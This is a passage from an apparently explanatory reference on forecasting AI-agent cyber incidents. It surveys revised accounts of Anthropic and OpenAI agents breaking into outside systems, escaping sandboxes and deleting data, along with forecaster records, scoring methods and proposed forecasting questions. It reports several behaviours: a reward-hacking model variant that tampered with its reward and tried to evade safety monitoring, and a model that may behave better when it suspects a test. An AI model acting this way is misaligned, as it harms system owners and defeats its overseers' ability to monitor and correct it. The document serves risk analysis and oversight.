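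The follow-up questions show why a model's own explanation is unreliable. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to attack the real company, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not cover such a system. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outsider would see the answer.

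Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so its September account keeps the original cause and adds another. But some of the earlier reassurance no longer holds, because the newest model's decision to stop, one reason for Anthropic's "cautious optimism" in July, may have been luck.

The account of the damage was also revised, both up and down. The September assessment added Opus 4.7's deletions. A day later, Anthropic corrected the assessment because the internal research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several.

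First explanations of an incident are more reliable about what an agent did than about why it did it. A forecaster using the July report might have counted none of its three cases as misalignment incidents, then had to count all three six weeks later. A company under pressure to disclose quickly will often have only the transcripts to go on. It also has an interest in finding a cause that better configuration can fix, although Anthropic's revision went against that interest. METR's independent investigation could change the account again.

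### Can alignment improve with capability?

The September assessment also contains the strongest evidence that incidents may become rarer. In five runs of each of 12 simulated scenarios, most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 on Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, where 1 is best. The two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely until it investigated the incidents, so it can't have trained the models to do well on this measure, and the improvement seems to have come from other changes in training.

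Anthropic built the scenarios to provoke a fault it had already seen in Mythos 5 and other models, so they may miss any new form the fault takes in a later model. The trend was also uneven. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, up from 2.4 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

Capability and good behaviour can improve together if misbehaviour comes largely from flawed training tasks. Anthropic says that tasks a model can cheat on, or cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misalignment. To test this, its researchers used 80 real tasks of that kind to train the reward-hacking variant of Opus 4.8 that attacked a simulated Hugging Face. In other simulations, that variant tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring.

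On this account, preventing misalignment depends partly on quality control. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after it saw signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and let the flagged tasks back in only after repairs. But before the freeze, Anthropic had been producing tasks faster than it could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

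AI systems could do more of the alignment work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper, makes that claim in its title and targets ten alignment failures. If automated researchers can do this work reliably, it would no longer depend on the small number of people who specialise in it, and it would speed up with each new model.

A list of targets also limits what such a result can prove, because someone has to name a failure and find a way to measure it before an automated researcher can reduce it. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the behaviour behind its incidents because the company had never tried a hacking exercise with no solution within its scope and mixed signals about whether it was real. An automated researcher working from a list of known failures would not necessarily have found that behaviour either. It might also reward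 hack, learning to satisfy the measure without removing the fault.

The same kind of automation is already speeding up capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Automation would have to speed up safety research by a similar amount just to keep pace with capabilities, and nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research.

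### Pauses, outside reviewers and a lawsuit

Institutions can also slow risky work or force changes to it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, a week before it disclosed its incidents, and paused riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Pauses like these prevent incidents while the agents are not running and give engineers time to build lasting barriers. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cyber tests and most of the paused training with new monitoring in place, having judged for itself that the new measures were good enough.

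Outside reviewers could make such decisions less private, and their access has grown. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the review to be published without redactions. METR has wide access to transcripts for its investigation of the four incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also promised to embed third-party evaluators in the company as part of its commitment to pacing AI development.

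Giving reviewers more access does not always give the public more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

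Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic discovered the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR. In the short run, this scrutiny raises the disclosure rate, so more oversight could increase the number of recorded incidents even as the actual number falls.

California turned to compulsion on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta goes further than most practitioners in treating the attack as a security problem. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over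 a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The fines alone would hardly deter anyone. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though a court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI works would matter more than the money.

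The complaint has already added to what the public knows. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure covers many kinds of lapses, not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. But liability could also make companies less open if they conclude that whatever they write down will end up in a complaint.

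According to the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas it had taken nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. But no automatic safeguard stopped the run, which continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

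### Could AI follow aviation?

Commercial aviation shows that an industry can become safer as it grows. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one accident per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one per 810,000 in 2020–2024. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers grew about fourteenfold between 1970 and 2019, according to World Bank figures, so the risk fell faster than travel grew.

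Aviation made accidents rarer with methods that optimists recommend for AI, including layers of protection, independent investigations and rules that apply to every airline. But an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave better because it suspects a test, as Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done.

Aircraft designs also change slowly. Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, so engineers can apply what they learn from one accident for decades. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A fix that works on one model may need retesting on the next within weeks. Crashes are also hard to miss, and airlines know how many flights they operate. AI developers, by contrast, have overlooked break-ins for months and rarely publish how many runs could have caused one.

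The pace of growth may be the biggest difference. Passenger numbers grew by about 5.5% a year, so cutting risk by a little over 7% a year was enough to reduce deaths. If the number of agent runs that can reach real systems doubled every year, the incident rate per run would have to fall by more than half each year, or about 97% over five years, for total incidents to decline.

Real incidents become rarer only if the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate falls by a larger factor than exposure grows. For example, if exposure triples and better training halves the attempt rate, barriers would have to cut the success rate by more than a third. AISI's simulated tests suggest that attempt rates can fall by far more than half between two releases, as they did from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. In the same tests, attempt rates rose in newer OpenAI models.

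## What have forecasters predicted so far?

Most of the probabilities forecasters have published for AI-caused cyber incidents are for a single severe event, such as an attack that kills people or costs billions. They are evidence of how bad incidents could become, but they provide very little evidence about whether agents will break into more systems next year or whether each run is becoming more dangerous. Most were also made before the Hugging Face break-in.

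A forecast can be scored if it includes an event, a deadline and a probability. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 4% chance scores 0.0016 if it doesn't happen and about 0.92 if it does.

### Questions already settled

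The most carefully defined question is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which ran from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. For a "yes", an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be attributed to a state-backed group, and disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries. A two-hour outage would have counted as disruption, but spying alone would not. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened.

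Two older questions had the same outcome. In the forecasting site Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 people took part. The final forecast for an attack using large language models (LLMs) before 2025 was 0.4%. One death or $10 million in damage would have been enough for an attack to count, according to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked about a much larger AI cyberattack by the same deadline in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, and forecasters gave it 0.5%.

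These results have excellent Brier scores but are weak evidence of skill. The percentages are the last ones before each question closed, when little time was left for anything to happen. Three events that didn't happen are also too few to distinguish a small risk from a moderate one. If each event had a 4% chance, the probability that none would happen was 88%. At 20% each, it was still 51%.

### Open questions with numbers

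The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts from a survey that closed on 10 June 2026. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has two relevant markets: Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and the smaller Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026*, which had only seven traders. The probabilities were as follows on the dates shown:

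| Forecasters | Date | Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | End of 2050 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Same event | 70% | End of 2050 |
| The same survey, general public | May–June 2026 | Same event | 35% | End of 2050 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 40% | End of 2031 |
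| Manifold | July 2025 | AI directly causes $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths | 34% | End of 2026 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | Same event | 45% | End of 2027 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | A company worth over $10 billion suffers serious damage from its own AI agent | 21% | End of 2026 |

Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. Experts and superforecasters both give the institute's event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62% and 70% chances they give it of ever happening yields roughly 16% and 18%. Metaculus users gave 40% to a more severe event by almost the same date. Nearly anything that met their threshold would also meet the institute's, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

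The larger Manifold market gave inconsistent probabilities of 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. If nothing had happened by the end of 2028, those prices would imply a 4% chance in 2029 and, if nothing happened that year either, a 36% chance in 2030. Nothing about AI explains such a jump, so the prices probably reflect too little trading.

Every event in the table covers more than cyberattacks. The institute's forecasters most often expected harm from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The institute's damage threshold of $100 billion is also 100 times the $1 billion threshold for a tier 4 catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid* concludes that even a $10 billion attack on the grid looks qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. A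 $1 billion event should therefore be more likely than the institute's figures for $100 billion events.

Other forecasts in the same survey bear more directly on whether more capable AI causes more harm. The experts estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, first assuming slow AI progress and then rapid progress. The median estimate for 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. For 2050, the medians were 1% and 5%. These experts therefore think more capable AI makes the worst outcomes much more likely, although their forecasts don't cover ordinary computer break-ins.

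### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

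Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, "catastrophic" included civilisation-scale damage to things such as privacy or democracy. Three of the risks are relevant here:

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
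| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average, so they don't show how widely individual experts disagreed.

The figures can't be added together because the categories can overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that those capabilities make possible, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both. The chance of at least one catastrophe in these two categories would be 21.5% if they overlapped completely and 42.5% if they never overlapped. Adding the figures for all 18 risks would give an impossible probability of at least 180%. The researchers did not ask for the chance that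 at least one catastrophe would happen.

The 21% also covers biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, not just cyberattacks. The researchers raised the threshold for financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, which suggests that losses could build up over time rather than come from a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could have had in mind $100 billion in losses and no deaths.

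Each figure is an average of the experts' answers, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. If half the panel said 2% and the other half 40%, the average would be 21%, although nobody gave that answer. For example, in October 2024 the Metaculus question *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (dschwarz and will_aldred) had a median answer of 5% and an average of 10.1%. The Delphi researchers report that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was.

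They also warn that the participants are specialists in AI risk without proven forecasting records, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated only a 0.01–0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but they were asked about catastrophes that kill 800 million people. The different definitions explain some of the gap between the estimates, but nobody knows how much.

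### Predictions that are hard to score

In November 2026, Maxime Fournes, who campaigns on AI risk, gave a 50% chance of a major AI-related cyber catastrophe within a year. Whether his forecast comes true could depend on what counts as "major". Even with a clear definition, a single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the catastrophe happens, so the outcome alone won't show how well he judged the risk. As a campaigner, he has a reason to publicise a high estimate, though the estimate may still be right.

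If the risk is constant, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year. Fournes's figure is more than ten times that. He may have a much smaller catastrophe in mind than the experts did, or he may expect the risk to rise quickly.

Amodei worried that a swarm could take over the internet 6–12 months from September 2026, or between about March and September 2027. He gave no probability, and he was describing what a more capable swarm could do, not predicting that one will exist. His worry can justify precautions, but it can't be scored as a forecast because the absence of a takeover couldn't prove him wrong.

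The forecasting company FutureSearch took a very different view when it considered a possible shutdown of the global internet before 2028. It described AI's offensive abilities as "far below the threshold required to trigger systemic global collapse". Dean (2025) made another conditional forecast in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimating how likely an AI system would be to succeed if it tried to take full control of its own servers. The forecast does not cover how often a system would try.

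The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) states its forecasts in words that correspond to probability ranges on an official scale. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber threats more frequent and more intense. The NCSC's earlier *Impact of AI on cyber threat* made much the same judgement for the two years from January 2024. The 2025 assessment does not specify a count of attacks that would show whether its forecast was right, and attacks could increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

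NCSC's other main judgement, which is easier to check, was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still need to take part. AISI's Zero Energy results don't clearly refute this because they came from a test. Neither does the system Google reported in November 2026, because it automated only part of an attack. Google forecast fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which means between February and May 2027. If Google is right, whether NCSC was wrong will depend on whether "to 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year.

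Business forecasts are mostly vaguer. Rick Caccia, who runs the security company WitnessAI, expected the first major AI-driven cyberattack in 2026 (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026, *Twelve CEOs Share Predictions for 2026*). Whether the Hugging Face incident counts depends on what "major" means. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) sorts the expected changes into periods of up to 36 months, beginning with "more convincing phishing", but gives no probabilities.

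The insurance analytics firm CyberCube and the ratings firm Moody's made general predictions for 2026. CyberCube predicted, for example, that AI would reward disciplined companies. Moody's predicted that AI threats would become "more prevalent and pronounced", according to Geller in *Moody’s forecasts growing AI threats, regulatory friction for 2026*. Insurers have more reason than most to quantify these risks because they have to price them, and any numbers they use to set prices would be more useful than these outlooks.

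### How well have AI forecasters done?

Forecasters have a longer record on what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with the results at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks but much too low on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions. The best Cybench score was 35% when they made their predictions. They expected it to rise to 62% by the end of the year, but it reached 82%.

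Participants underestimated AI's hacking skill. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The group was nonetheless unusually worried about AI, since three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Participants gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the participants' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

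The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel also substantially underestimates progress. AISI made the same kind of error with Zero Energy.

Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't show that these forecasters also underestimate rare harms, because a benchmark measures skill, which is only one of the factors behind an incident. They could still overestimate how often agents or criminals will use that skill. There is weak evidence that forecasters also underestimate exposure, meaning how many agents can reach real systems. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the result was $30.4 billion. But revenue is only a rough guide to exposure.

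### Three methods with one year of evidence

One way to forecast is to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This works well for common events such as car crashes, but badly for events that have never happened. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for events with little history, gives the chance of an event in the next period as (past events + 1) ÷ (past periods + 2). The result depends largely on which periods the forecaster chooses. AI agents caused no known catastrophe in 2026, so treating that year as one period gives a 33% chance of a catastrophe in 2027. Treating it as 12 monthly periods raises the chance for 2027 to 48%. Using four yearly periods without a catastrophe, from 2023 to 2026, lowers it to 17%.

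Base rates are more useful for undirected break-ins, because some have happened. Five of the six known cases of 2026 were break-ins. If break-ins occurred independently at five a year, the chance of at least one more in the following year would be over 99%. If Anthropic's four cases count as one because they share a cause, the rate falls to two a year and the chance to about 86%. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same, but companies have since tightened their tests and may be running many more agents.

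One way to forecast is to extrapolate a measured trend, and the FBI's figures for cybercrime losses are one of the few long series available. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The institute's median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. The experts may be too cautious or may expect better defences.

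The series would still be poor evidence about autonomous attacks, because it includes fraud in which a person deceives the victim. Forecasters have no comparable series to extrapolate for undirected break-ins. Capability has been measured for longer, but forecasters have to guess how it translates into incidents. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* also warns that AI's cyber abilities are developing faster than people's ability to evaluate them.

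Expert judgement can take account of facts that have no historical data series, such as a company's new monitoring or a model's odd behaviour in tests. Its weakness is that experts lack the daily feedback weather forecasters get, and nobody has yet been able to check a run of forecasts about AI catastrophes. The Delphi researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the institute's 2026 survey, however, the superforecasters gave the higher figure. Agreement between the two groups is mildly reassuring, but both may have relied on the same few reports.

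Conditional forecasts can make expert judgement easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic and how that risk would change if AI models passed particular tests. When a model passes one of the tests, readers can look up the risk the experts predicted in that case and see whether they expected the capability too late. The estimate of harm still depends on untested judgement.

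## Which forecasting questions would test the claim?

Few published predictions about AI incidents include both a number and a date. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect incidents such as agents' unauthorised access to outside databases to become "more frequent and consequential" as AI improves, but they give no figure for frequency or severity. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says of a major AI-assisted attack that "something's eventually going to happen". His prediction has no deadline, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

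There is no agreed count of incidents even for 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited outside platforms. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents breached hundreds of systems in 2026, while Bouke found 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 that met his criteria. All three could be right because they count different things, so a forecaster has to choose one thing to count before the year begins.

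### Shared rules

The ten questions below are this reference's own proposals. They share these rules:

- An intrusion occurs when an agent gets into a computer system or account without the owner's permission. Using a stranger's password or token counts, even if the owner left it exposed online. A failed attempt doesn't count.
- All intrusions by one operator's agents in the same test or job make up one incident, however many agents or victims there are.
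- An incident belongs to the year in which the intrusion began, not the year in which somebody disclosed it.
- The evidence must be a public account by the operator, a victim, a government body or an investigator who saw the logs. An anonymous claim isn't enough.
- Two people classify each doubtful case separately, and a third decides if they disagree.

Most of the questions allow six months after the end of 2027 for late disclosures. Bouke's audit includes 19 incidents for which the months of the event and its disclosure are both known. The median gap was three months, and 17 of the 19 were disclosed within six. Typical delays are probably longer, because the audit ended in September 2026 and could not include incidents that were still secret.

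The questions cover what an agent did and to whom, but not why. When a second person re-coded Bouke's incidents, the two coders agreed 86% of the time on whether several agents had coordinated, but only 55% of the time on whether the task was possible within the agent's scope. They disagreed mostly because the reports left out this information and one coder was more willing to guess.

Under these rules, 2026 had about eight undirected intrusions. Two involved OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face and had earlier used strangers' access tokens on the same platform. Anthropic disclosed four. Bouke lists two more, in which Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark reached real systems. Gemini broke into three real systems and stopped each time after it identified the target as real. The Australian statistics portal case is a possible ninth, but The Record, which Bouke cites, reported growing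 doubts about whether OpenAI's agent had hacked the portal.

### The questions

1. Will AI agents carry out at least ten undirected intrusions into third-party systems in 2027? Public accounts that appear by 30 June 2028 settle it. Forecasters also give their probabilities for at least five and at least 20. If a person told the agent to attack one system and it entered another, the incident counts, unless the instructions were loose enough to cover the victim.

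2. Will the incidents in question 1 have at least four separate causes? Incidents share a cause if the same organisation built the environment in which the agents were working. The sources and deadline are those of question 1. If nobody reveals who built an environment, the incident shares a cause with any other at the same developer.

3. Will an agent doing ordinary work, outside any test or training run, carry out at least one undirected intrusion in 2027? The sources and deadline are again those of question 1. Work inside an AI company counts if somebody meant to use the result. If the operator won't disclose what the agent was doing, the incident doesn't count.

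4. In Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, will the number of runs with an undirected intrusion, per 100,000 exposed runs, be at least twice as high in 2027 as in 2026? A run is exposed if network logs show that the agent could reach an outsider's system. Anthropic, or an evaluator with access to its logs, must publish both years' figures by 30 June 2028. The question is void if it does not, or if either year has fewer than 100,000 exposed runs.

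5. Will OpenAI's next flagship model try to deliver malicious code more often than its predecessor in AISI's simulated supply-chain test? The flagship is the first model that OpenAI releases in 2027 and calls its most capable, and the predecessor is the last model it described that way. A "yes" requires a rise of at least five percentage points and a 95% interval that excludes zero, with at least 300 runs per model. AISI's published results by 30 June 2028 settle it. If AISI changes the test, it must rerun the older model, or the question is void. A twin question asks the same about Anthropic.

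6. Will a single incident in 2027, in which an AI agent did most of the technical work, cause more than $100 million in damage? Company accounts, court findings, government estimates or two independent insurers' estimates settle it by 31 December 2028. Stolen money, ransoms, repairs and lost business count, but falls in share price do not. If a source gives a range, its midpoint applies. Forecasters answer separately for directed and undirected attacks.

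7. Will such an incident cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people? The deadline, sources and rules for doubtful cases are those of question 6, and official casualty figures also count. Deaths count only if an official inquiry or a court names the incident as a cause.

8. Will a national government publicly attribute a directed attack that took place in 2027 mainly to an AI agent? An official statement by 30 June 2028 must say that an agent did most of the work, or give a share above 50%. "AI-enabled" and "AI-assisted" aren't enough, and neither is a government's repetition of a company's claim without an assessment of its own.

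9. Will the median time to detection for the incidents in question 1 be less than seven days? The clock runs from the start of the intrusion until the operator learns that its own agent was responsible, including when the victim reports it. The sources and deadline are those of question 1. If an account gives only a range of dates, the midpoint applies. The question is void if fewer than five incidents have both dates.

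10. If a slowdown begins in the first half of 2027, will agents carry out at least ten undirected intrusions between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2028? A paired question asks the same if no slowdown begins. A slowdown means that at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI stop training their most capable models for 60 consecutive days, or that a law or court order makes one of them do so. Company statements, laws and court records settle the condition, and public accounts by 31 December 2028 settle the count. A pause that began in 2026 qualifies only if it covers 60 days of 2027.

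| Question | Claim it tests | Comparable result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undirected intrusions | Total | About eight |
| 2. Separate causes | Total, allowing for clusters | Two |
| 3. Outside testing | Total, in ordinary use | None known |
| 4. Intrusions per exposed run | Rate | No usable denominator |
| 5. Same-test attempts | Rate, attempts only | Up at OpenAI, down at Anthropic |
| 6. Damage above $100 million | Severity | None known |
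| 7. Damage above $1 billion | Severity | None known |
| 8. Government attribution | Total, for directed attacks | None known |
| 9. Time to detection | None directly; helps to interpret the counts | Nine days at OpenAI, about seven months in one Anthropic case |
| 10. With and without a slowdown | Total, on the present course | Not applicable |

Questions 4 and 5 could mislead even if everyone follows the rules. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on the agents' message board. If intrusions followed the same ratio, reducing such tasks from 22% of a test to 5% would lower the overall intrusion rate by about 70%, even with the same models. The drop would be a real gain in safety, but it wouldn't show that the models had improved. Anthropic should therefore report intrusions on never-solved tasks separately.

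For question 5, AISI should give both models the same instructions, token limit and reasoning setting. Bouke reads an OpenAI chart as showing that almost no agents joined the message board at the three lowest reasoning settings, but about 7% did at the highest. A new model run at a higher setting than its predecessor could look worse for that reason alone.

### How much can a count prove?

Suppose one forecaster expects eight undirected intrusions in 2027, about as many as in 2026, while another expects companies' new precautions to cut the number to four. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly *n* of them when a forecaster expects *m*:

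P(*n*) = *m*^*n* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *n*!

Dividing the probability under eight by the probability under four gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecast over the other. The factorials cancel, leaving:

ratio = (8 ÷ 4)^*n* × e^(−(8 − 4)) = 2^*n* × e^(−4)

With nine incidents, the ratio is 512 × 0.0183, or about 9 to 1 in favour of the forecast of eight. With six, it is only about 1.2 to 1, so the forecasters would learn almost nothing from the result. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely would put 90% on the forecast of eight after nine incidents, but only 54% after six.

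The same method can test whether incidents are becoming more common. If one forecaster expects eight incidents, the same number as in 2026, and another expects 16, then a count of 15 would favour growth by about 11 to 1. A count of 12 would be 50% higher than in 2026 but would favour growth by less than 1.4 to 1.

These ratios are too high if incidents come in clusters. For example, if each fault always produces three incidents, nine incidents are only three independent events, and the forecasters in effect expected 8/3 and 4/3 events. The ratio is then 2³ × e^(−4/3), or about 2 to 1.

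| Incidents in the year | If all are independent | If they come in threes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 to 1 for four | 1.9 to 1 for four |
| 6 | 1.2 to 1 for eight | 1.1 to 1 for eight |
| 9 | 9.4 to 1 for eight | 2.1 to 1 for eight |
| 12 | 75 to 1 for eight | 4.2 to 1 for eight |

Incidents were even more clustered in 2026. Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's tests, also ran the tests involving Gemini and Muse Spark. Six of the eight incidents therefore come from one firm's tests, and the other two come from OpenAI. This is why question 2 is about the number of separate causes.

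Clusters also complicate forecasts based on the number of runs. If each of 1,000 runs has a 0.2% chance of an intrusion and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion is 86%. If the runs all depend on the same network setting, they may all succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 0.2%. For dependent runs, Bouke's formula gives a range from 0.2% to 100%.

Undisclosed incidents can reverse the conclusion. If every incident became public, four recorded incidents would favour the lower forecast by 3.4 to 1. But if only half became public, the higher forecaster should expect four recorded incidents and the lower forecaster two, so a record of four would favour the higher forecast by 2.2 to 1. Forecasters should therefore state what share of incidents they expect to become public, and question 9 gives them some evidence for that estimate. If operators take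 months to find their agents' intrusions, many intrusions from late 2027 will still be unknown when question 1 closes.

### Why one rare event says little about a forecaster

The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, works well over many questions but poorly on a single rare event. If one forecaster gives question 7 a 2% chance and another gives it 10%, they have very different views of the danger, because the first expects such an incident about once in 50 years and the second about once in ten.

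Lower scores are better. If no such incident happens, the 2% forecaster scores 0.02² = 0.0004 and the 10% forecaster scores 0.10² = 0.01, a difference of less than 0.01. If one does happen, they score 0.96 and 0.81, so the 10% forecaster does better by 0.15, though both scores are poor.

If one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance of happening in a year and another gives it 10%, a year without the event barely helps show which forecast was better. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 90%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 to 1. It would take about 27 independent questions of this kind, all without an event, to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. Even if the true risk were 10%, the first forecaster would get the better score nine times out of ten.

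Forecasters can learn more by also asking question 6 with thresholds of $1 million and $10 million. Losses of that size should be more common, so forecasters would find out sooner whose estimates were too low. But accuracy in forecasting small losses is only indirect evidence of accuracy in forecasting very large ones, because a billion-dollar incident may require a different kind of failure, such as one that spreads through a supplier to thousands of companies.

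### If the present course changes

The prediction assumes the present course continues, so a pause or a new law could make question 1 resolve "no" without showing the prediction was wrong. Both are plausible. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models in 2026, and California's November recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

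Question 10 addresses this by asking for two forecasts, one that assumes a slowdown and one that assumes none. Only the forecast whose assumption comes true is scored, and the other is void. If a slowdown begins, nobody finds out how many incidents the present course would have produced. Forecasters also have less reason to work hard on the forecast for the less likely case. If a slowdown has a 10% chance, the forecast that assumes one has a 90% chance of never being scored.

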